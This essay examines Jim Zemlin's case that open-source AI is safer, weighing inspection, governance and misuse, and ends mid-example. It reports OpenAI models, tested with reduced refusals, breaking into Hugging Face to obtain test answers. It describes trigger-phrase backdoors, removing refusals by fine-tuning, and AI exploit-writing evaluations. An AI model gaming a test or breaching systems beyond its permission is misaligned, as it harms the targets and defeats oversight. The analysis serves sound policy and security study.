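# Jim Zemlin's case that open-source AI is safer and more trustworthy

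## Jim Zemlin's argument in outline and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Jim Zemlin is the chief executive of the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit that supports Linux, the operating system on most of the world's cloud servers, and hundreds of other software projects that competing companies build together. Since 2023 he has argued in keynotes, interviews and blog posts that companies should develop AI the same way. He says they should open their models, code and data because AI that outsiders can examine and improve is safer and more trustworthy than AI that a few firms keep to themselves. Critics answer that criminals and hostile governments can also download powerful open models, and that nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

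### Zemlin and the Linux Foundation

On Intel's podcast *InTechnology*, around December 2023, Zemlin recalled that he had come in twenty years earlier to run the business side of Linux: legal defence, the infrastructure its programmers work on, and the job of persuading industry to adopt it. IBM, HP, Intel and several other companies had organised the foundation's predecessor in 2000, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2023), in *Are Open AI Models Safe?*

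Programmers at many companies write the code. The foundation holds a project's name and other assets, while rival firms share the decisions through governing boards and technical committees. This arrangement is called neutral governance, and Zemlin argues that it prevents any competitor from changing the licence and leaving everyone else stranded. Two of the foundation's projects are very important to AI. Kubernetes manages software across large groups of servers, and PyTorch, which Meta handed over in 2022, is the toolkit most developers use to build and train models.

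Companies pay for much of this through membership fees and sponsorship, and the foundation also sells conference tickets and training. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in its newsletter that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became a Platinum Member in October 2026. At a members' meeting in February 2026, Zemlin said the foundation was gaining roughly three new members a day, according to All Things Open's *Open source is critical infrastructure, not just a development model* (2026).

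### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. DeepSeek did not publish the model's dataset or training code, and Zemlin noted in *We Have No Moat* (2025) that the AI company Hugging Face was trying to recreate both.

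Open-source AI, in the strict sense, comes with its code, its weights and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fits that description, but the label is also used more loosely. A headline on the page of the Open Source Initiative's *If DeepSeek wants to be a real disruptor* (2025) calls another Ai2 model, Tülu 3, "fully open-source". Ai2 published the data and code for its own stage of training, but it started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose original training data Meta has kept private.

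Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, and the weights stay private. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected organisations in April 2026 through *Project Glasswing*, its programme for securing critical software.

Zemlin often says "open source" when he means open-weight. In his slides for the foundation's 2026 North American summit, *Sometimes you eat the bear. Sometimes the bear eats you* (Zemlin, 2026), he marked the "models" layer of AI as open because of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and similar models, though a few slides later he called open weights without open data "half a movement". The distinction affects his argument because tracing a model's faults to its training data requires open-source AI in the strict sense, while the weights alone are enough for both wide access and misuse.

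### The premises and the conclusion

Zemlin makes his case in pieces, a few sentences in one interview and a slide or two in the next keynote. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders can inspect an open system.
2. More people can therefore find and fix its faults.
3. Openness keeps a few firms from controlling who may use AI and on what terms.
4. Restricting open AI would not work anyway.
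5. So open AI is safer than closed AI and deserves more trust.

On Intel's podcast, Zemlin gave his fullest version of the argument that openness lets people inspect AI models. He said nobody really knows how foundation models work. These are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Openness, he said, would let people observe them, understand their biases and trace the data that went into them. He credited this formulation to Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist.

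The premise about finding and fixing faults comes from the history of software. In July 2026, Zemlin said that open source "let everyone see, improve, and secure the technology they rely on" (Linux Foundation, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, 2026). His better-known phrase, "thousands of eyes", supports this premise less than it seems to, because he used it in *DeepSeek Proves It* (Zemlin, 2025) to talk about finding cheaper ways to produce intelligence, not about finding security flaws.

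Zemlin has written that "democratic access" for countries, companies of all sizes and charities will be a building block of innovation. When discussing restrictions, he compares open technology to rain, which nobody can pause or stop.

The premise that restriction would fail differs from the others because it supports the view that open AI is unavoidable, not that it is safe. If the premise is true, governments have little to decide, and the sensible course is to prepare for open models whatever their dangers. If it is false, or true only of models that are already public, Zemlin's case depends entirely on his premises about inspection, repair and access.

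Those three premises lead to the conclusion only if openness helps defenders and ordinary users more than it helps attackers, an assumption Zemlin seldom states. A critic can accept all three and still reject the conclusion by denying this assumption, and most of the serious disagreement is about it. The foundation has come closer to addressing it than Zemlin did in his early remarks. In its July 2026 post, the foundation concedes that no single developer can control released weights and that openness alone does not guarantee trust, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have.

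### What "safer" means

Zemlin runs together at least three meanings of "safer", and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

One meaning of "safe" is *secure against attackers*. Zemlin has this meaning in mind when he talks about signing software packages so that users know they are genuine, or about listing every component in a program. Security in this sense involves protecting both the AI system itself and all the other software that someone might use it to attack. Publishing a model's code may well help protect the AI system, while its published weights make the other software harder to protect.

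Or it can be *reliable for its users*. On the podcast, Zemlin worried that inexperienced programmers cannot tell when an AI tool has made something up and so make their software worse, a problem that involves no attacker. He called for transparency so that people could work out why it happens.

The remaining sense is *unlikely to cause a catastrophe*, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Zemlin has said the least about this. In 2023 he dismissed as vague the argument that "20 years from now something terrible might happen", and attributed it to incumbent companies that wanted everything closed. Liang took the worry more seriously on a panel with Zemlin in February 2024, which the venture capital firm a16z published as *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker and colleagues, 2024). Liang accepted that people could misuse models for disinformation or to help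 build bioweapons, and asked how much risk a model adds when the same information may be available elsewhere. Asking about this added risk, called the marginal risk of a release, is far better than asking whether something terrible might happen in 20 years.

Linux's security record is relevant to the first meaning. It is slightly relevant to the second, since people who can see code can also correct ordinary errors in it. It is almost irrelevant to the third, because an operating system does not provide instructions for culturing a pathogen.

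### From 2023 to 2026

The Linux Foundation took up AI before Zemlin's case was well documented. It billed him as a keynote speaker for its Vancouver summit in May 2023, where AI was a main theme of the keynotes, according to the foundation's *At Open Source Summit North America, community strength lit up Vancouver* (2023). The analyst Rob Strechay raised the worry there about control by a few firms, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *The AI tornado and the future of open source* (2023). In Bilbao that September, the foundation launched the Generative AI Commons, whose tasks included a framework for rating how open a model is, according to an attendee's notes in Scott Logic's *LF Europe Summit Journal Day Three* (2023). Neither the Vancouver recap nor the Bilbao notes quote Zemlin on AI.

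*Are Open AI Models Safe?*, which the foundation posted in June 2023, is not Zemlin's work either. Wladawsky-Berger, a retired IBM executive who once led that company's Linux initiative, wrote it. He treated the safety of open systems as a question already settled in software.

Zemlin's own emphasis in 2023 is clearest in December, when he argued for transparency on the podcast and told a San Jose conference that calls to restrict open AI were "futile at best". SiliconANGLE reported the remark in *As enterprises adopt AI, open-source leaders worry about regulatory and proprietary issues* (2023).

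In 2024 the discussion turned to defining openness. The February panel debated degrees of openness, and the foundation later published its Model Openness Framework for grading models. Zemlin urged developers to explain to policymakers which parts of AI are open and to head off their most immediate concerns with technical fixes. One such fix was content provenance, which he had already promoted on the podcast. The foundation hosts C2PA, a standard for attaching provenance information to media. W3C (2026), the web's standards body, describes this information as verifiable and tamper-evident.

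Zemlin's argument changed in 2025 because of DeepSeek, and safety nearly dropped out of it. In two posts that February he argued mainly from speed and cost, and in Amsterdam in August he cited DeepSeek's model as proof that open models can be "equally performant", according to InfoQ's *Zemlin at Open Source Summit EU*. Evidence that open models have caught up supports the claim that nobody can hold them back, but it also means misuse could do more harm, since a more capable model is more useful to an attacker.

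Zemlin returned to security in 2026 with much more alarm. In April, *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) warned that AI had become very good at finding unknown flaws in software. He spent much of his keynote at the May summit in Minneapolis on the same danger, and another part on open data. He still considered data the one closed layer of AI. This account of the keynote relies on his slides, which are not a transcript, and the title slide misdates the summit to June. RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) does confirm that security, data and open models were among the event's main themes.

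Zemlin was due to open the Prague summit on 7 October, according to the Linux Foundation's programme entry, *Welcome Opening Remarks* (2026). The entry is too brief to show whether his argument had changed again.

### Zemlin's interest in the outcome

Zemlin is open about having a stake. While explaining on the podcast why a neutral nonprofit should hold the assets of shared projects, he said he was "talking my own book", a trader's phrase for recommending what one already owns. In February 2025 he prefaced his prediction that open source would win with "In my (biased) view".

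Zemlin has a stake in this argument because his foundation grows when companies build things in common, and many of its members sell chips, cloud computing or services that run on or alongside open software. If the model is free, customers have more money to spend on those products. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips, published an open letter on its website against banning open models, with Microsoft, IBM and Meta among the backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). The foundation also backed the letter. By September it had taken in an AI security alliance that Nvidia had started, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

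However, Zemlin's interests are mixed, and he would gain little from attacking closed developers outright. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, are top-tier members of the foundation's new body for AI agents, and the foundation is a partner in Project Glasswing, which relies on a closed model.

None of this refutes Zemlin, because who pays him has no bearing on whether outsiders find faults faster in open systems. But he is wrong to dismiss warnings about AI because incumbents profit from them, since the same reasoning would rule out his own argument.

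A speaker's interests do affect which numbers he chooses, and some of Zemlin's need checking. The survey he presented in San Jose, in which 41% of respondents preferred open-source generative AI and 9% preferred proprietary products, was the foundation's own. In his 2026 slides, he credits an estimate of $24.8 billion a year in "unrealized enterprise value" from open models to Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT who is also the foundation's chief economist. One of those slides gives the time that open models take to catch up with closed ones as "3–6 months" and, a line or two below, as "measured in weeks". In a February 2025 post, he had put it at 24 hours. That figure seems to rest on Hugging Face's imitation of an OpenAI research tool, which came out a day after the original. Zemlin described the imitation in the same post as "not yet comparable".

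## Trust through inspection, traceable data and neutral ownership

On Intel's podcast, Zemlin called for inspection of language models because he thought society could not count on them otherwise. To him, tracing a model's data meant finding out what data went into it, who owns that data and whether it was shared properly. But a developer can "open" a model by releasing any of a dozen or more things, and each lets outsiders check something different.

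### What each release lets outsiders check

Ai2's OLMo 3.1, from December 2025, is a good test case because Ai2 released so much of it. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page, anyone can download the finished model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, along with the three datasets used to train its base model. Going by its name, the largest dataset contains 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

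Suppose the model sometimes gives out a private individual's phone number. With only the weights, a researcher can run the model thousands of times on her own machines, measure how often this happens, find out which questions lead to it, and try to train the model to stop. To find out how the model learned the number, she also needs the training data, which she can search, and the code Ai2 used to clean that data, which might explain why a filter missed the number. Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through training, would narrow down when the model learned it.

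Anyone checking a model's benchmark scores needs the test code and the test questions. If they also have the training data, they can find out whether the model was trained on the answers. A technical report gives them only the developer's account, which they have to take on trust unless they can compare it with the code and data.

With most open-weight models, she would never find out where the phone number came from. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, found a growing supply of open weights but far fewer releases of data and methods. OpenAI, for instance, released its gpt-oss models under a permissive licence but disclosed little else. OLMo had the highest score when the firm launched its Openness Index.

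Older figures also suggest that open weights and wider disclosure do not always go together. In autumn 2023, the Stanford centre that Liang directs scored models from ten large developers on transparency about how they were made, how they work and how people use them. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 came first with 54 out of 100, but OpenAI's closed GPT-4 came third with 48, according to SiliconANGLE's *How the open-source world is wrestling with security and licensing issues* (2024). Amazon's closed Titan Text scored 12.

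Without the training data, researchers "cannot scientifically understand how a model is working", said Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Ai2's OLMo project, in VentureBeat's *Truly open source LLM from AI2 to drive critical shift*. That goes too far, since the researcher with the phone number learned a good deal from the weights alone. Searching the data works for a phone number, but it may not explain a political slant, which could come from millions of unremarkable documents.

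### Why weights are hard to inspect

In its July 2026 post, the Linux Foundation wrote that anyone can "inspect" an open-weight model. The word comes from software, and it means much less when applied to weights. Programmers write source code line by line for a purpose, and a reviewer who finds a flaw can usually point to the lines at fault. Nobody writes a model's weights that way, and a reviewer cannot search the roughly 32 billion weights in OLMo 3.1 for the one that holds a given fact or rule.

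The difference matters most when someone has hidden a behaviour on purpose. A developer, or an outsider who slipped documents into the training data, might teach a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Such a backdoor in ordinary software has to exist as instructions, which a careful reader may find, but in a model it exists only as a pattern across billions of numbers. Testers who never type the phrase will see nothing wrong.

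Still, the best reply on Zemlin's side is that access to the weights lets outside researchers run experiments that closed services do not allow. A customer of a closed service can normally do little more than send it questions and read the answers. Researchers with the weights can record a model's internal activity while it answers and look for patterns that accompany, say, a false statement. They can then strengthen or suppress those patterns and see whether the answers change. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and see what it will then do. They can keep a fixed copy for another team to test a year later, whereas a company can change a closed service at any time. They also know they are testing the model without any filters a company has put around it.

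These experiments provide evidence about a model, but less than source code provides about a program. They can show that a model has a hidden behaviour, but a team that finds none may have missed one. The experiments also do not require public weights, since a closed developer could let selected researchers do the same work under supervision. Zemlin could fairly object that the public would then have to trust the developer's choice of researchers. But his argument from inspection supports wide access for researchers more strongly than it supports unrestricted downloads.

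Inspection works much better on the rest of an AI system. The foundation pointed out in its July post that an agent, which uses a model to carry out tasks, also includes a harness, the software that feeds the model information and acts on its output. People can read and test a harness as they would any other program, so Zemlin's comparison with Linux works well for this part of the system. Nvidia has released NOOA, an open-source research framework meant to make agents' behaviour easier to trace and audit.

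### The Model Openness Framework and OpenMDW

Zemlin acknowledged in April 2024 that with large language models "the definition of openness gets a little tricky", SiliconANGLE reported. His foundation responded with a grading system. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a complete release into 17 components and sorts them into three classes, with Class I the highest. The uses in the table come partly from a presentation by the Generative AI Commons, the foundation's group behind the framework.

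| Class | What the developer must release | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data | Run, study and fine-tune the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data | Understand the training process and check benchmark claims |
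| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper | Audit the model from end to end and reproduce a similar one |

A developer must release every required component under a suitable open licence to earn a class, except for training data, which the framework accepts under any licence or none. The Open Source Initiative has its own definition of open-source AI and describes its requirements as a threshold across these classes, so a model can earn a low class without meeting the definition.

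White and colleagues treat openness as a yes-or-no matter and grade only how complete a release is. Zemlin was less strict in Hong Kong in 2024, when he presented the framework as suited to a world where openness is a spectrum, according to Computer Weekly's *How open source is shaping AI developments*. The difference affects which models count as open. White and colleagues do not accept Llama 2's licence as open because it restricts how people may use the model, so they give Llama 2 no class. But Zemlin put Llama first when he listed open models in his 2026 slides.

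Even a Class I rating does not mean a model is safe, because White and colleagues exclude AI safety, bias, security and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) from the framework's scope. A developer could meet every requirement with a model that writes malware on request. Developers also rate their own models by entering information into a web tool that works out the class, and White and colleagues rely on other people to report false claims.

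The foundation has tried to fix the licences too. Many developers had released weights under software licences, and White and colleagues warned that these fit badly because weights are data. They thought a developer might even demand royalties once its model was widely used, though no court had tested this. In 2025 the foundation introduced OpenMDW, which covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data under one set of terms. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 in May, along with Nvidia's plan to use it for future releases of four model families, including Nemotron. Zemlin said that adopting OpenMDW gives organisations "greater confidence" to build and deploy AI in the open. It may well do so for a company's lawyers, but a licence only sets out what people may do with what a developer has released and does not show how a model behaves.

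### Open data, the missing half

Zemlin has been inconsistent about how much training data matters. In slides from May 2026, he called open weights alone "half a movement" but also presented models with undisclosed training data as open-source successes. Two months later the foundation defended open weights as a basis for secure AI without asking developers to publish their training data.

Zemlin can reasonably accept open weights now while pressing for the data, but he cannot claim the benefits of traceable data for open-weight models whose data outsiders cannot trace. His reasons for wanting open data had also shifted by 2026. In the slides, he argues that the leading labs are winning because of proprietary data, and that if the data stays closed, the value of the models will too. His case for open data no longer mentions bias or the tracing of faults, which mattered to him in 2023.

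Zemlin's first remedy is the Community Data License Agreement, which gives organisations standard terms for sharing data, much as open-source licences do for code. He said dozens of lawyers from the largest technology companies had worked it out. Its permissive version, 2.0, deals specifically with the right to train models.

He also points to Overture Maps, where Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom pool mapping data in a common format. On the podcast he put their investment at about $30 million, and in the slides he calls the project a template for sharing data between competitors. But maps are an easy case, because the companies that contribute the data also want to use the result, while newspapers and book publishers would be handing over what they sell.

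To supply training data, Zemlin proposes an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He thinks there is little time left because copyright lawsuits, websites that block automated collection and national data rules are closing off sources. He estimates that licensing everything from the major publishers would cost $1–3 billion, and points out that at least three leading labs already pay for data separately. "If we spend $470B on the metal, we can spend $5B on the substance," he wrote. He does not explain the $470 billion figure, and on the same slide he puts American spending on data centres in 2026 at $700 billion. His point holds with either figure, since $5 billion is only about 1% of the lower one.

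It is less clear what the money would buy, because Zemlin's estimate does not separate permission to train on a book from permission to let everyone download it. Publishers would surely charge far more for the second, if they agreed to it at all. His consortium might end up with excellent training data that its members can use but outsiders cannot examine. Members would share the cost of the data, but it would be little more traceable unless the consortium let researchers search the collection without copying it.

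### Provenance marks on content

C2PA has come up repeatedly in journalists' questions to Zemlin about AI safety and in their reports of his views on it. He promoted it at two 2024 conferences, one in Hong Kong and the other KubeCon, where he said, "Sometimes the answer to problems in tech is more tech", according to ITPro's *The future of generative AI lies in open source*.

C2PA attaches a signed record to a file. A camera that follows the standard writes the picture's origin into this record, and editing programs can add what they changed. The software computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture, includes it in the record and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can later check the signature and recompute the fingerprint. If someone has altered the picture since it was signed, the new fingerprint will not match the one in the record.

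Zemlin described this as "immutable" watermarking, which is too strong, because a screenshot copies the picture without the record. A missing record therefore proves nothing. A valid record can help a newspaper establish that a photograph came from a particular camera, but it is little evidence of safety, since a model that attaches flawless records to its pictures may still give dangerous advice. Closed developers can use the standard as easily as open ones, so it favours neither side of Zemlin's argument.

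### Neutral ownership

Zemlin's other ground for trust is neutral governance, which does not depend on anyone inspecting a model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. On Intel's podcast shortly afterwards, Zemlin called this an example of poor governance. He described OpenAI as for-profit companies within a "captive nonprofit" and contrasted it with the neutral governance of his own foundation's projects.

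OpenAI and foundation projects both have a nonprofit at the top, so nonprofit status cannot explain the difference between them. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a single company's technology, and customers had no vote and could not take the models elsewhere. In a foundation project, no member can change the terms alone. The open licence also lets anyone who dislikes the project's direction copy the code and continue developing it independently.

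The foundation now applies this arrangement to AI agents through the Agentic AI Foundation. Its projects include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data; Goose, an agent; and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Zemlin said it had gained more than 184 members in under four months and had seven working groups, including ones on security, identity and tracing what agents do. Members such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft take less risk in building on Anthropic's protocol if Anthropic cannot change it alone.

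This is a good reason to rely on MCP's terms, though it does not make an agent that uses MCP secure. It also does not cover the models themselves, since none of the three projects is a model. Meta, DeepSeek and Nvidia each decide what to release and on what terms, and any of them could keep its next model closed. A body can also be neutral among its members while outsiders have little say. Zemlin told his audience to "Be in the room or live with what gets written without you" when he urged them to join the groups writing standards for agents.

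The survey he presented in San Jose in December 2023 supports his case for neutral ownership better than his case for inspection. SiliconANGLE reported that 95% of respondents considered neutrality important in governing generative AI, while 41% preferred open-source products and half preferred neither open-source nor proprietary ones. The figures show demand among the people the foundation surveyed, but preferences are not evidence that open models are safer. Even the 95% may overstate the commitment to neutrality, since respondents could favour it without giving anything up, whereas Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP.

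## Security through many defenders, and the misuse objection

Advocates of open-source software have argued for decades that when more people read code, they find more flaws and make harmful code harder to hide. Zemlin's security case for open AI depends on the same argument.

### The analogy with software

In October 2000, a panel advising the US president on whether the government should use open-source software for supercomputers gave an early official version of the many-defenders argument. It thought that access to the code made hidden trapdoors less likely and meant more programmers would find and fix bugs. Wladawsky-Berger, who co-chaired the committee that set up the panel, relied on its report when he treated the question as settled in 2023, but the panel had written only that open source "may offer potential security advantages".

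Both sides can cite the xz backdoor of 2024 as evidence. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, and then secretly added a backdoor that could have given access to a huge number of servers. Open-source communities had traditionally assumed that contributors meant well, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). Anyone could have read the code, but hardly anyone did. Yet Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, caught the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. He could trace the delay to its cause because the code was open.

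Linux distributors then withdrew the bad version within days, and users gladly went back to a clean one, since people running flawed software are usually the potential victims and want the fix. The analogy with AI weakens here because people who misuse a model are the attackers. If a developer learns that its open-weight model helps people break into networks, it can publish a safer version, but those people will keep the old one.

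### The security half of the May 2026 keynote

In the second half of his Minneapolis slides, Zemlin presented attackers as winning, at least for now. His main figure was the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. He showed this falling from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026, meaning attacks now begin, on average, a week before the patch is released.

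The figures come from Google and its security firm Mandiant, and Zemlin got some of them wrong. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) reports that the average was already minus 1 day in 2024 and gives minus 7 as the estimate for 2025. The fall is alarming, but it is weak evidence of what AI has done. Both years came before Claude Mythos Preview, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI and still traces most breaches to human and systemic failures.

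Mythos Preview is better evidence. Zemlin reported that it had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before maintainers have a fix, and had written 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with 2 by its predecessor. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Zemlin said it let attackers run code on someone else's machine, but Anthropic said it let them crash the machine remotely, which is less serious. OpenBSD is open source, so anyone could have found the flaw in that time, but nobody reported it. On the other hand, the open code made it easy for Anthropic to look for flaws.

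To show how AI can help defenders, Zemlin cited a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, saying that AI systems had found 54 flaws in four hours at an average of $152 each. DARPA had planted 63 flaws, of which the seven teams' systems found 54 and patched 43, according to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and $152 was the average cost of a competition task, not of a flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the four hours were the cloud computing time each team received. More impressively, the systems also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 real flaws. All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, which fits Zemlin's case, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits for using AI models.

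On a slide comparing attackers and defenders, Zemlin wrote that attackers have frontier AI "directly or via open-weight" models. He also listed open models among the defenders' tools, but put them after two programmes that give vetted defenders access to closed models.

### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

One of those programmes was Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to the Linux Foundation, ten other outside partners and over 40 additional organisations, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also gave $2.5 million to two security efforts through the foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

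Zemlin welcomed Glasswing because it would give the best tools free to maintainers, who look after open-source programs. He wanted access "evenly distributed", and he called the present "the most dangerous period" because attackers might pull ahead while everyone else adjusted. But Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because attackers could not download the model. Zemlin can consistently want open AI in the long run and accept a closed model in an emergency, but only if he does not claim that openness is always the safer choice.

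Glasswing also exposed a weakness in the claim that many people will find *and fix* flaws. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Some delay is normal, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may miss fixes that nobody announces. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

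Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it, while volunteers maintain many of the other projects. Those volunteers also receive a flood of worthless AI-written reports. In January, such reports led the maintainer of cURL, a data-transfer tool, to stop paying rewards for bug reports. The foundation's own survey, *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026*, found that false alarms from scanning tools increased workloads by 30%. AI has made it easier to find possible flaws, but someone still has to check and fix them. Zemlin recognised this in May when he asked companies to fund the maintainers they depend on.

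### Equal capability and the Hugging Face incident

The Linux Foundation gave its fullest answer to the misuse objection on 27 July 2026. It conceded that nobody controls released weights or can easily trace modified versions, but argued that defenders need models of "equivalent capability" to detect and respond to attackers who use advanced AI, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The same day it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which Nvidia, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several dozen other organisations planned to build tools to find and fix flaws in AI software.

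Glasswing's participants for a time had a better model than most attackers, whereas an open model would give both sides the same capability. That may not be enough for defenders because, as Zemlin pointed out in May, they have to deal with every flaw while attackers need only one working exploit. But Glasswing reached only about 200 organisations, and an open model could help the many others that Anthropic did not select.

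The foundation's main example came from Hugging Face, whose website is the usual place to share open models. In July an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). To find out what the agent had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services' filters blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

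Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, with their refusals reduced, and they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders.

The foundation wrote that Hugging Face had faced an "imminent cyberattack" and could analyse and remedy it only because it had open models. Hugging Face's own account describes a break-in that had already happened, and credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis but not the repairs. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

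The filters blocked Hugging Face, not the secrecy of the weights, and a closed developer can relax its filters for defenders it has vetted. But the middle of an attack is a bad time to apply for vetting, and a company already running a model on its own machines doesn't need to. The foundation could also have put more emphasis on the fact that OpenAI's models attacked another company even though OpenAI had kept their weights private. But critics can point out that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals, which anyone can do to an open-weight model.

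GLM-5.2 is also useful to attackers. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Hugging Face benefited from the lack of a filter on its log, and an intruder would benefit just as much from help with exploits.

### The critics' case

Criminals and hostile governments can run an open-weight model where its developer cannot see what they do. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, strengthen a filter or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases a model's weights.

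The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove that by fine-tuning the model. Other people then download the altered copies without needing any skill themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that when Tech Against Terrorism tested models for their usefulness to terrorists, it found almost no guardrails on open-weight models altered in this way. Because a test of the model as released will miss the worst of the potential harm, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to assess an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

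A release also cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this irreversibility as one of the distinctive risks of open weights, and notes that major open releases have been closing the gap with the best closed models since January 2025.

Government testers at AISI have measured that gap for hacking. They found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

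In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 also never took full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one success in ten is weak evidence of how Kimi K3 would do against a well-guarded company. The result is more worrying for a small firm with old software and nobody monitoring its network. TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released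 the weights.

AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In his May slides, Zemlin celebrated the narrowing of this gap as a success for open models. A lag of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would put comparable open models between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat a jump that large. But if they do so on the usual schedule, most of the flaws Anthropic reported will still have no known patch when those models arrive.

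### Marginal risk and filtered training data

Defenders of open models reply, much as Liang did in 2024, that critics should count only a release's marginal risk. An attacker who can get the same help from a search engine, an older open model or a closed model with weak filters gains little from a new release. This is a sound way to assess a single model, and it rules out many exaggerated fears. But researchers do not yet know how much risk open weights add compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

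The difficulty is choosing what to compare each release with. Suppose a developer releases a model slightly better at hacking than the best open model available, and three months later a rival releases one slightly better than that. Each can truthfully say that it added little. After ten such releases, attackers have a far better tool, though no developer has made a decision that looked dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release also makes the next one easier to excuse.

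Another reply is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned, although someone with the right data could still try to teach it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that any technical safeguard on an open model will withstand only some degree of tampering. Filtering also conflicts with the foundation's argument, because a model that knows less about attacks is less useful to defenders trying to understand them.

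### When a release helps defenders more

Whether releasing a model does more good than harm depends heavily on how many people install fixes for the flaws it finds. Suppose 10,000 companies run the same open-source program, which contains many undiscovered flaws. While the best models stay closed, well-funded attackers still find some of the flaws and break into 1,000 companies a year. A developer then releases a model that is very good at finding such flaws. More attackers can now find them, and if nobody fixed anything, break-ins would double to 2,000 a year.

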